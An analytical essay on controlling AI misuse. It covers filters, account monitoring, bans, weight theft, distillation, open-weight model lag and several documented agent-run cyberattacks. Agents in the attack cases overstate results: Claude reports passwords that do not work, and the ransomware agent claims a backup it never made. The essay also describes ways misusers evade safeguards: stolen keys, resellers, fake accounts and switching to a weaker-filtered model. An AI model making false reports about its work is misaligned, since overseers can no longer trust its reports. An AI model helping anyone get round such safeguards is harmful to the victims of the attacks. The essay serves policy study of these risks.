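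The filters worked here by limiting the researcher to a weaker model, the best one that would still answer. That protection may not last, because the models that still answer will get better as companies replace old models with new ones.

Filters do worse when legitimate and dangerous work look alike. Another customer used Claude Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application on poxviruses in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. The filter allowed this because the research could help scientists weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. The filter also did little to stop two researchers working on venoms and toxins. Anthropic had designed it to keep novices away from known biological weapons, but these researchers were experts working on new compounds. Anthropic concluded that no filter can reliably detect such users'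 intentions, and that it can safely offer its most advanced biological capabilities only through programmes for trusted users.

A provider could make its filters stricter, but they could then block far more harmless requests than dangerous ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one request in 10 million is dangerous, and a filter stops 99 percent of those but also blocks one harmless request in a thousand. Out of a billion requests, it would stop 99 of the 100 dangerous ones and about a million harmless ones, or roughly 10,000 harmless requests for each dangerous one. The wrongly blocked users would mostly be virologists and security researchers, whose ordinary work resembles an attack. Anthropic's enforcement figures count banned accounts rather than blocked requests, so they don't show how often this happens.

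### Watching an account over time

Some harmful projects look innocent when each request is viewed separately. A Russian buyer used Claude to obtain goods, probably for government and defence customers, and each price inquiry or supplier search was unremarkable. A Chinese studio used Claude to run a network of more than 20 dating apps, with instructions that read like ordinary role-play. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 fake personas on these apps talking to at least 25,000 real people. To notice such operations, a provider has to compare many conversations and often many accounts.

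Agents make misuse easier to detect in one respect, because they take many steps and each one can be monitored. Suppose monitoring has a 2 percent chance of flagging each step of a harmful task. Over 100 steps, the chance of at least one flag is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 percent. But this assumes the flags are independent, and a disguise that works once will probably work again. Even if they are independent, the first flag comes after about 50 steps on average, and the agent may have done the damage by then.

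Anthropic's cases suggest that abuse can continue for weeks. Members of an extortion group used one stolen key, the code that lets a customer's software use a model, to attack other organisations for about three weeks. A lone French-speaking activist used stolen keys to run a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks, and got inside at least 14 of 42 targets. Individual break-ins are much faster. In one, attackers went from one stolen token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

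A provider has a much better chance of stopping a plot that needs months of work than an attack that takes a few hours. If it notices a three-hour attack three weeks later, it can still help the police, but it is too late to help the victim. Agents are best at fast technical jobs, which leave the provider the least time to react.

A user's technical skill is also becoming a less reliable sign of how dangerous they are. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account on the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed and the actual or potential harm. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first six months to 56 percent in the next six, though better detection may explain some of the rise. The highest-scoring users stood out mainly for having the model do hands-on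 work inside networks they had already broken into. Technical skill was a weak predictor, so a provider that watched only for experts would miss some of its most dangerous users.

Monitoring also requires records, and some customers use services that don't retain the content of their conversations. This protects confidential work but leaves the provider little to investigate. After its filter blocked the chikungunya request, Anthropic investigated and found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Claude isn't available. The platform used one of these services to hide what its users were asking.

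### Bans, stolen keys and resellers

A provider can ban an account when it is confident that the user has broken its rules. The table combines figures that Anthropic published in August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 |
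| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 |

Bans grew almost eightfold between the last two periods, but abuse may not have grown at the same rate. Anthropic may have gained customers or improved its detection, and a single organisation can open thousands of fake accounts. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 3 percent to 11 percent. Mistaken bans may be more common than the last column suggests, since most banned users never appealed.

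Banning an account doesn't necessarily keep its owner out. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts linked to the life-science platform and worked with partners to take down the network that connected it to Claude. The operator regained access within days, and within weeks was using new subscriptions under fresh identities. If each of an attacker's accounts lasts three weeks and takes three days to replace, the attacker has access 88 percent of the time.

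When Claude wouldn't answer a question, the same platform sent it to a competitor's model. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards. That may be true of each system, but a user who can choose among several equally capable systems will go to the one with the weakest safeguards.

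Some people avoid opening their own account by stealing keys from legitimate customers, who then pay for the computing and appear responsible for what the thief does. Others sell access through stolen keys or fake accounts. The poxvirus application, for example, came through a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. Resellers matter for Bengio's argument because people who lack the skill to evade bans can pay a reseller to do it.

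A stolen API key hides the user's identity, but the user still faces the same refusals and filters unless the key belongs to a vetted customer with looser limits. Buyers also may not get the model they paid for. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly supplied a different model and stole its customers' logins.

Reporting harmful users to the police can stop them as well as their accounts. Anthropic shares some of its findings with governments, and ypyl reports that in 2026 Anthropic gave itself discretion to hand over personal information and conversations on a "good faith belief", without a court order. This may speed up urgent cases, but customers have to trust the company to judge when to disclose private conversations.

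Reporting a user is easiest when the material itself is evidence of a crime. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American organisation that receives reports of child sexual abuse. In 12,614 of them, software had matched a file to known abuse material. A conversation about viruses is seldom such clear evidence, and the police may be unable to act if the user is abroad or nobody can identify them.

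Together these controls give a provider a reasonable chance of detecting a harmful user and sometimes of stopping one in time, but they can't guarantee either. Suppose six people in the world try to use hosted models for mass murder, and each has a 10 percent chance of getting past the controls. The chance that at least one gets a usable agent is 1 − 0.9^6, or about 47 percent. If the provider cuts each person's chance to 1 percent, the chance that at least one succeeds falls to about 6 percent. Hosting can therefore greatly reduce the danger, even though Bengio is right that nobody can keep every harmful user out.

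### Models that stayed behind closed doors in 2026

A provider that doesn't trust its controls can keep a model from the public. Anthropic has done this with Claude Mythos Preview, one of the first two models to complete the 32-step simulated break-in. Guru and colleagues describe Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic studies the offensive cyber abilities of its most capable model before releasing it more widely, to design safeguards before attackers get access.

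Only one misuse case in Anthropic's September report involved Mythos models or Claude Fable, its most capable public model, and that was an attempt to copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers. This is only modest evidence that restricted access and stronger filters were working, because Anthropic selected the cases and can report only the misuse it detects.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models (the most capable ones) until its misuse filters improve. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes the aim as keeping safety and security measures in step with development. The announcement implies that Anthropic didn't consider its existing filters good enough for its next models. The pause doesn't affect what people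 can do with models already on sale.

Restrictions of this kind cost providers revenue. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026), Anthropic estimated in its filing to sell shares to the public that customers who broke its rules brought in 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. It also warned investors that stricter enforcement could slow its growth. A company under more financial pressure, or less concerned about misuse, might keep such customers.

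Governments can also restrict access. In June, Amodei called for mandatory testing of advanced models and government power to block dangerous ones, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Within days, the Trump administration declared Anthropic's most advanced models a security risk and banned access for everyone outside the United States. Good Morning America's *Anthropic halts access to powerful AI model* (2026) reports that the company halted access in response. Whatever its value for national security, such a ban is a poor way to screen out people who want to commit mass murder, because it excludes legitimate users abroad, such as hospitals, while still admitting would-be murderers in the United States.

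### Who loses access and who decides

Restricted access also keeps useful tools from people who would never misuse them. A large American company with a legal department can probably get through vetting more easily than a small clinic or an independent security researcher, though the clinic and the researcher may also need the model to defend themselves. People without access also have to trust whoever has it. A company that withholds a model from the public still has it, and can share it with chosen partners or a government.

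Restricting access could therefore concentrate power. In the worst case, it would keep agents from a lone attacker but not from an official or executive who wanted to rule by force. It would also not stop dangerous people inside the company, such as an employee who wants to free an AI or thinks AI should replace humanity.

In his FAQ, Bengio considers the objection that limiting access would reduce people's freedom and make it harder to fight a rogue AI with many safe ones. He replies that only superhuman systems that are "not demonstrably safe" need limits, and that safe systems could help with defence. He wants a broad and representative group to govern superhuman AI, and thinks it would be safest for international organisations to develop the most powerful systems. Committees would make the important decisions about early tests, so that no single person controlled a new system.

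Bengio also estimates that cutting access by a factor of 1,000 would cut the risk of catastrophe by almost as much. This fits the earlier example of a million users, in which the chance of an attempt fell almost in proportion to access. The calculation assumes that the remaining users are as dangerous on average as those who lost access. Good vetting would select less dangerous users, but people with harmful plans may try harder than others to get in.

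Bengio's reply works better for misalignment than for deliberate misuse. A developer might be able to show that a system won't pursue harmful goals of its own. Showing that it is safe whoever uses it would be much harder, because an agent that can find a network's weaknesses can help either repair or exploit them. By that standard, the most capable general models might never qualify for unrestricted release, so his exception would do little to answer the worry about power. In 2026, Anthropic and the American government made the decisions instead of the institutions he had proposed. Anthropic decided whether to release its own models, and the government decided which countries could use them.

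## Whether the models themselves can be kept from spreading

Identity checks, filters and bans work only while a model runs on its provider's computers. They can't stop someone who has a copy of the weights, or a rival company that has learned to train an equally good model. Bengio's fifth step therefore also depends on how quickly a capability spreads beyond the company that first produced it. This can happen when a developer publishes the weights, when somebody leaks or steals them, when a competitor trains on the model's answers, or when training becomes cheap enough for others to repeat the work.

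### Open releases and how far they trail

Companies publish the weights of capable models themselves, and they did so often in late 2026. Mistral, a French company, released the roughly one trillion weights of its Large 4 model in late October. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and Amazon published those of Ergo on 1 December.

For each open-weight model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as well on an index of many tests to when the open model's weights were released. By this measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind and Ergo was 175. Among older models, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 in 2024. The lag has varied between about two and six months without a clear trend.

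Other testers mostly find longer lags. In May 2026, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, reports an average lag of four months since January on an index the group compiles. The group's previous estimate, from October 2025, was three months.

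Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. Developers can train models on public questions, deliberately or not, so the longer lag is probably closer to what a user would notice on unfamiliar work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that when Epoch AI gave six leading models 11 tasks from its staff's work, the open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

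Hacking ability matters more here than general ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by AISI, the British government's testing body, estimates that open models trail the frontier in hacking by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The best open model AISI tested was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, found a similar gap, judging GLM-5.2 about equal in hacking to Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

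Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 that summer but was still well short of the best closed models. According to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated break-in on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the break-in once in ten attempts. In a separate test of 41 browser flaws, the best models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did.

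Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, closed much of that gap. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) compares the two models on three newer simulated networks with stronger security. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June, five months before Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro. Neither model completed the institute's hardest network.

| Tester | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag |
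|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 | General | About 8 months |
| Edwards and Emberson | Average of the leaders, January–May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 64 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo | General | 175 days |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Hacking | About 5 months |

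All these figures compare open models with closed ones that outsiders could test. As Raschka notes, companies may have had equally good private models earlier, so the lag between open models and the best existing model is probably longer.

### What a few months are worth

When a capability first appears in a closed model, the world has until open models catch up to prepare for anyone being able to download it. If preparing takes longer than that, the defences won't be ready in time. A hospital system that needs nine months to replace its old software is exposed for three months if open models lag by six, and for five months if they lag by four.

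The window is shorter in practice because people don't notice a new capability on the day it appears. UK AISI reported on 1 December that GPT-6 Astra could get through Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated network at the time. Adding 4 to 7 months to that date gives April to July 2027 for a downloadable equivalent. But Epoch AI was already testing Astra in October, and counting from then moves the range to between February and May. The calculation assumes that open models will stay as far behind closed ones as usual. The institute warned in July that it could not predict from its estimate whether open models would repeat the unusually large jumps of the spring.

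Even a short lag leaves a sizeable difference in ability. If the length of task an agent can finish doubles every 3.6 months, a model four months behind the best one can handle tasks a little under half as long, and a model seven months behind can handle tasks about a quarter as long. An attacker with downloaded weights would therefore usually face defenders with better agents. The defenders' lead is less reassuring when an attack needs only a fixed level of skill, because a model that has reached that level is dangerous however far ahead the best one is.

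The danger can grow even if the lag stays the same. The December results suggest that the gap on hacking has broadly held while the models anyone can download have become much more capable. If the lag holds, each new capability in the leading models will reach downloadable models after a similar delay, and no developer can recall a model once people have copied it.

### Leaks and theft

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, its new language model, to researchers who applied for them. About a week later somebody posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. Meta sent takedown requests, but copies kept circulating. In January 2024 a Mistral model also appeared online without permission, and the company's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an over-enthusiastic employee of a customer with early access. Neither leak required exceptional hacking skill, since any one person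 with a working copy can pass it on.

Since then the leading companies have guarded their best weights much more closely. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the American research institute RAND, lists 38 ways an attacker might obtain them and sorts attackers by resources. The attackers range from one capable person with a few days and about $1,000, through criminal groups with around ten professionals, several months and up to $1 million, to the best-equipped states, which might put a thousand people and $1 billion into a priority target over several years. The report defines five corresponding levels of security. It concluded that no company could yet reach the highest, and that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies.

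This ranking is fairly reassuring about lone murderers, because a company with good ordinary security should be able to keep them out. States are the most likely thieves, and a government that stole a leading model would want to keep it for itself. But the stolen copy could still leak or be stolen again, because that government would have careless staff and enemies of its own. Insiders at the original company are a different problem, because they don't have to break in.

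The size of the newest models helps defenders somewhat, because larger files take longer to steal. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) gives Kimi K3's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. At one byte per weight, a stolen model of that size would take nearly 8 hours to copy at 100 megabytes a second. If the company capped outgoing traffic at 1 megabyte a second, copying it would take about 32 days, which gives someone time to notice. Anthropic announced limits of this general kind in May 2025, but they don't stop a person from carrying the weights out on a disk.

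In 2023, Bengio discussed keeping a dangerous system off the internet altogether. He said this would also require keeping its code and weights from leaking, and that even bad actors would have to follow the same procedures. He saw this as a reason for strong public policy, including at the international level.

### Copying a model through its answers

Even if a company keeps its model's weights perfectly secure, selling access to the model's answers can let others copy some of its abilities through distillation. A developer collects the stronger model's answers to many questions and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer still needs a decent model to start from and chips to train it on, but the answers supply worked examples that would otherwise take a lot of expert labour or trial and error to produce.

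In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents, and describes increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' output. In November a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American firms help to supply the training data.

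Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with American officials in July, according to Reuters. The technique is common and not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Prominent American developers, in turn, are building products on Chinese open models, according to Hsiao (2026) in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*.

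How much distillation has narrowed the gap between American and Chinese models matters more here than the dispute over rules. One American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, stopping distillation would widen the gap considerably. Documents can show that companies distil, but not how far behind they would be if they didn't. Interconnects, a newsletter by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, attributes Kimi K3 to steady work on data, algorithms, architecture and tools, with far fewer resources than the American leaders have. That account doesn't settle how much distillation contributed, because better data may include another model's answers.

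Providers look for distillers with the same account monitoring they use against other abusers, and it has the same weaknesses. A banned distiller can return through a reseller. It can also still train on the answers it has saved, whereas a banned hacker at least loses the use of the model. Withholding a model from general sale protects it better, because outsiders can't collect its answers to train on.

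### Training an equivalent from scratch

Training a model to a given level of ability gets cheaper over time, because chips improve and developers find training methods that need less computation. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes how this allows more people to afford to train a model of a given quality, and everyone to train a better model for the same money. The richest developers therefore tend to reach each new capability first, including dangerous ones, and others follow. The paper recommends using the time before others catch up to evaluate new models and prepare defences.

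If the cost falls to a third each year, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $11 million after two years, $1.2 million after four and $140,000 after six. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that better methods alone halve the computation needed about every eight months, which is roughly the same rate.

According to Epoch AI's records, the GPT-4 of March 2023 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train and scores 126 on Epoch AI's index. DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, took a fifth as many and scores 146. Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scores 148, close to GPT-5's 150, and took about an eleventh of GPT-5's computation. The computation figure for GPT-5 is speculative because OpenAI hasn't published it. Part of the reduction may also come from distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs.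 If so, a developer without a stronger model to learn from would need more computation than the two Chinese models used to reach the same scores.

Training a leading model is still a large industrial project. DeepSeek estimated that the final training run of its V3 model in 2024 cost about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and failed experiments. A lone person who wants to kill everyone won't be training a leading model soon. Cheaper training matters mainly because more companies and governments could then train and publish one. If each of five developers independently has a 10 percent chance of releasing the weights of some dangerous model in a given year, the chance that at least one will is 41 percent. With twenty developers, it is 88 percent.

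Knowledge of how to train a model is harder to contain than a file of weights. Researchers publish methods, engineers take what they know to new employers, and competitors learn from a successful product that something is possible. Bengio proposed in his FAQ that developers of large general systems should withhold "some of the important engineering tricks" as well as the code and weights. This would slow competitors but can't take away what they already know, and DeepSeek and others have published detailed accounts of their training.

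### Running a model after downloading it

Bengio's prediction that any hacker could instruct an open model assumed that hardware would keep getting cheaper. The weights of the best open models are free, but running them takes expensive machines. Compressed to half a byte per weight, Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes, almost 90 times the memory of a laptop with 16 gigabytes. Holding it would take 18 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each, and running it would take some additional memory. The chips would cost several hundred thousand dollars.

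Few people need to buy the chips, because cloud companies rent them by the hour and many firms host open models and charge by the amount of text. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt at the 32-step break-in cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, against about $85 with either Claude model in the comparison.

If an attacker pays a company to host the model, that company again stands between the attacker and the model, and it could monitor requests or ban accounts. Someone who rents bare machines and installs the weights there avoids most of this oversight, though the cloud provider still has a customer name and a payment record. The expense is therefore more likely to stop someone in a passing rage than a patient person with savings.

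Capabilities eventually reach models small enough to run without a data centre. In August 2025 Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson found that models able to run on consumer graphics cards matched the best models from a year or less before, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. If that still holds, after about half a year a new capability is available to anyone who can rent a server, and after about a year to anyone with a good gaming computer. No host or cloud company could observe its use on a gaming computer. However, the finding predates the largest jumps in agents' abilities, and the ability to do long tasks may be harder to fit into a small model than the abilities tested.

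### The case for openness

In an influential 2023 essay, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, argued that licensing and surveillance of AI models would probably fail or backfire. He compared a general-purpose model to a computer, which nobody can make safe for every possible use, and wanted governments to regulate uses instead of models. He warned that restricting models would leave full access to a few companies and governments, which would gain power over everyone else if the technology were powerful enough to justify the restrictions. He thought society would do better to let people study the technology and use it to defend themselves.

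His worry about power is serious, and the events of 2026 have not weakened it, since a company and a government decided who could use the strongest models. The proposal to regulate uses is weaker against the people Bengio had in mind. Laws against misuse deter people who fear punishment and stop people who can be caught after a first offence. They do not work against someone who is ready to die and whose first offence might kill millions.

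Bengio answers the complaint about openness by quoting Hinton, who asked, "How do you feel about the open-source development of nuclear weapons?" Almost everybody accepts that openness has a limit, but the comparison doesn't establish where AI models fall in relation to it. Unlike warheads, models have everyday uses such as translating letters. Bengio's own proposal is more moderate than the comparison suggests. He would restrict large general systems that somebody could turn into weapons and leave most specialised ones alone. He points out that democracies already regulate guns and monitor large flows of money without becoming police states, and argues that everyone can share in AI's benefits without being allowed to own the most powerful systems.

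*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues for assessing open models by their marginal risk, meaning how much danger they add to what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. Under its framework, an assessor should describe the threat, the risk and defences that already exist without open models, the evidence that open models increase the risk, how easily defences could adapt, and any assumptions made. Kapoor and his co-authors applied this framework to earlier studies of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found the research insufficient to establish the marginal risk either way.

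The newer evidence is about hacking. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, a model whose weights Z.ai has published, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser that were published but not yet distributed into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) treats the model's release as a natural experiment. He thinks GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Claude Mythos Preview, which some commentators had said would be a disaster in criminal hands. More than a month after the weights were published, he saw little public sign of one. A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures followed, and at the end of October he largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it. He also notes that an attack on a browser is only one stage of doing harm, since the attacker still has to get people to visit a malicious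 page.

Lambert's experiment provides useful evidence about common crimes, which would show up quickly, but much less about rare ones. If open weights led to an average of one catastrophic attempt a year, there would still be a 92 percent chance of seeing none in a given month. For the intent route, the marginal risk comes mostly from people whom a hosted model's controls would have stopped. In the earlier example, six would-be murderers each had a 10 percent chance of getting past a provider. An equally capable open model would be available to any of the six who could pay for the computing.

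Applying the test to one release at a time can also mislead. If each new open model raises the danger by 5 percent over the previous one, no single release looks alarming, but ten releases together raise it by 63 percent. An assessor can avoid this by comparing every release to the same fixed starting point.

Defenders of openness also cite open-source software, where many people can read the code, find mistakes and repair them, but the comparison holds only in part. Nobody can read billions of weights as a programmer reads code, so inspecting a model mostly means testing it and studying its internal activity. Outsiders can do that far better when they have the weights, and AISI uses open models in its own research on how models work. The comparison fails for repair, because a corrected program protects everyone who installs it, while a person who wants a model's flaw can keep the old weights.

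Open models also help with defence, because organisations can run them on private systems without anyone's permission. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the model-sharing company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against a break-in by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, thinks this is overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can change its own.

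### Slowing the spread by controlling chips

Governments have few ways to control model files, but they have more ways to control the machines that train models. The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the chip bans were a bigger problem for his company than money. Epoch AI's figures are consistent with his account. The Chinese open models it lists from mid-2025 to January 2026 took between about 4 × 10²⁴ and 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train, compared with a speculative 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5 and 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4.

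This is decent evidence that Chinese developers train with less computing power. It is weaker evidence that the controls are the reason, since American companies also have more money. The evidence on how much time the controls have gained is weaker still, because nobody can observe what Chinese companies would have built with unrestricted chips. The lag in hacking ability shrank between 2025 and 2026 while the restrictions were in place, and Reuters notes that distillation could undercut the controls by letting developers draw on American models instead.

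American open models give a rough idea of what tighter controls on China could achieve. By Raschka's figures, the best American open model was about three months further behind the frontier than the best Chinese one in early December. Even if Chinese open models vanished, anyone could still download Ergo, which was about six months behind the closed frontier. Tighter controls might achieve more than this in practice, because Amazon released Ergo partly in response to Chinese models and might not have released it without them.

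Besides denying access to computing power, a government can monitor its use by requiring developers to report large training runs, which are hard to hide because they need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Kimi K2.5 falls below that threshold but scores almost as well as GPT-5. As training becomes more efficient, a fixed threshold misses increasingly capable models, while a lower one covers many harmless projects. Neither threshold catches someone who only runs a model that others have trained, because renting a few servers looks like ordinary business.

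A capability spreads by whichever route is quickest, so closing the slower routes doesn't delay it while the quickest stays open. Suppose a dangerous capability would reach the public through an open release after 6 months, through a leak after 18, and through cheap independent training after 30. Perfect security at the leading companies would leave the delay at 6 months. A worldwide agreement not to publish such models would extend it to 18, and better security could then add up to 12 more. Such an agreement would need both the United States and China, and in late 2026 neither was moving towards one. The House Homeland Security Committee recommended building an American alternative to China's open models, and found that China deliberately promotes its own to make other countries depend on them.

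## What attackers have done with agents so far

An attack by an agent tests several steps of Bengio's argument at once, because someone has to want the harm, build a scaffold, gain access to a capable model and get it to pursue the goal. Since the summer of 2025, AI companies and security firms have described a few such attacks in enough detail to compare them.

The table lists the operator, goal and tools for five of these cases. GTG-1002 is Anthropic's label for a hacking group, and JADEPUFFER is the name Sysdig, a cloud security company, gave an attacker it couldn't identify.

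| Case | Operator | Goal | Model | Scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion campaign, 2025 | A criminal | Ransom | Claude | Claude Code |
| GTG-1002, 2025 | A group that Anthropic links to the Chinese state | Espionage | Claude | Claude Code with open-source tools |
| JADEPUFFER, 2026 | Unknown | Ransom | Unknown | Unknown |
| Attack on Taiwan's government, July 2026 | Unknown, perhaps Chinese | Apparently espionage | Not named | Hermes Agent and OpenClaw, with additions |
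| Agent that Symantec found, 2026 | Unknown | Money | Whatever models it could hijack | A program with about 74 tools |

As far as anyone can tell, all of these operators used someone else's model rather than training one for the purpose. In at least three cases, they also started from a scaffold that anybody could buy or download. This fits Bengio's prediction that hackers would add their own instructions to models that other people had built.

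### Two campaigns that ran on Claude

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal threatened to publish the data unless the victims paid, and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. Claude did much of the hacking, helped choose which data to take, and analysed the victims' financial records to work out how much to ask for.

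As the provider, Anthropic could see what the criminal typed and what Claude did in response, which is good evidence about how the two divided the work. But a provider sees less of what happens to the victims, and outsiders can't check the conversations.

GTG-1002 was more ambitious, targeting about 30 organisations. Anthropic concluded with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes a framework in which one instance of Claude broke a large attack into small technical tasks and passed them to other instances. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work.

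That percentage measures how much of the work the agents did, not how much the attack depended on them. The operators seem to have kept the decisions that mattered most to them. According to Guru and colleagues, people set the strategy, and the agents worked out how to carry it out, adjusting when they met unexpected systems. A person also directed the final step, moving the stolen files out of the victim's network.

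Even so, the agents saved a lot of labour. If people have to do only 10 to 20 percent of the work, the same staff can run five to ten times as many attacks. For a state that already employs hackers, agents mainly make it possible to run more attacks. A lone attacker would instead gain the skill to attempt such an attack at all, but GTG-1002 is poor evidence about that because its operators were evidently skilled already.

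Only a handful of the roughly 30 attempts succeeded, though the victims included government and critical infrastructure organisations in several countries. Claude often overstated what it had found, and sometimes reported stolen passwords that didn't work. The attackers therefore needed someone to check its results, as ordinary customers do when they use unreliable agents.

Guru and colleagues gave GTG-1002 their maximum risk score of 100, although several low-risk accounts in their study used more than its 30 distinct attack methods. The median banned account used 16. GTG-1002 differed in having a scaffold that linked the stages of an attack, so its agents could move between them without waiting for instructions. This slightly qualifies the finding that scaffolds are easy to write. Any beginner can get an agent running, but in 2025 expertise still seems to have helped in building a good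 scaffold for espionage.

People and agents divided the work in a similar way in other intrusions. A group that the security company Trend Micro tracks as SHADOW-AETHER-040 broke into six Mexican government bodies between 27 December 2025 and 4 January 2026, with an agent's help at every stage. The evidence is unusually direct because the group's conversations with the agent leaked, and Trend Micro could match them to activity it was already following. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes another case in which a person set the objectives and made the important decisions while specialised agents did the work. That attacker also took over the victim's AI service and used it to continue the attack.

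### JADEPUFFER and the missing key

On 1 July 2026 Sysdig announced what it considered the first documented case of ransomware run from end to end by a language model. Ransomware encrypts a victim's data so that the attacker can demand payment for the key. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes an agent that got into one server, used it to reach a separate database server, encrypted 1,342 configuration records there, deleted whole databases and left a ransom note.

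Sysdig never saw the agent's instructions or learned which model it used, so it inferred from the traces that an agent was at work. The code was full of plain-English notes explaining each action, which language models routinely write and human hackers rarely do. After one failed login, the agent diagnosed the problem and sent a working correction 31 seconds later. It also responded sensibly to ordinary text that somebody had planted on the first server, which a conventional attack program would have ignored. In all, the agent took more than 600 separate actions.

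These are good reasons to think that a language model did the technical work, but much weaker reasons to think that nobody was in charge. According to HSToday's *The ‘First’ AI-Run Ransomware Attack Still Needed a Human to Begin*, Clark later said in an interview that a person had chosen the victim and set up the computers behind the operation. Somebody had also obtained the victim's database password in an earlier break-in and given it to the agent.

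Brandefense's *Agentic Ransomware* (2026) nevertheless states that the agent discovered the target itself. Clark's account is more reliable because Sysdig collected the evidence. But Clark is also partly inferring what humans contributed, since the original report lists the password's origin as unknown.

The attack also failed as extortion. The agent generated a random key, displayed it once and never saved it or sent it anywhere, so the victim could not have recovered the data by paying. The payment address in the note matches a standard example in Bitcoin's documentation, but it is also a live account that has received about 46 bitcoin over the years. Clark can't tell whether the model copied the example from its training data or the operator really controlled the account. The agent also wrote that it had saved a copy of the databases before deleting them, but The Next Web (2026) reports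 that Sysdig found no sign that it had.

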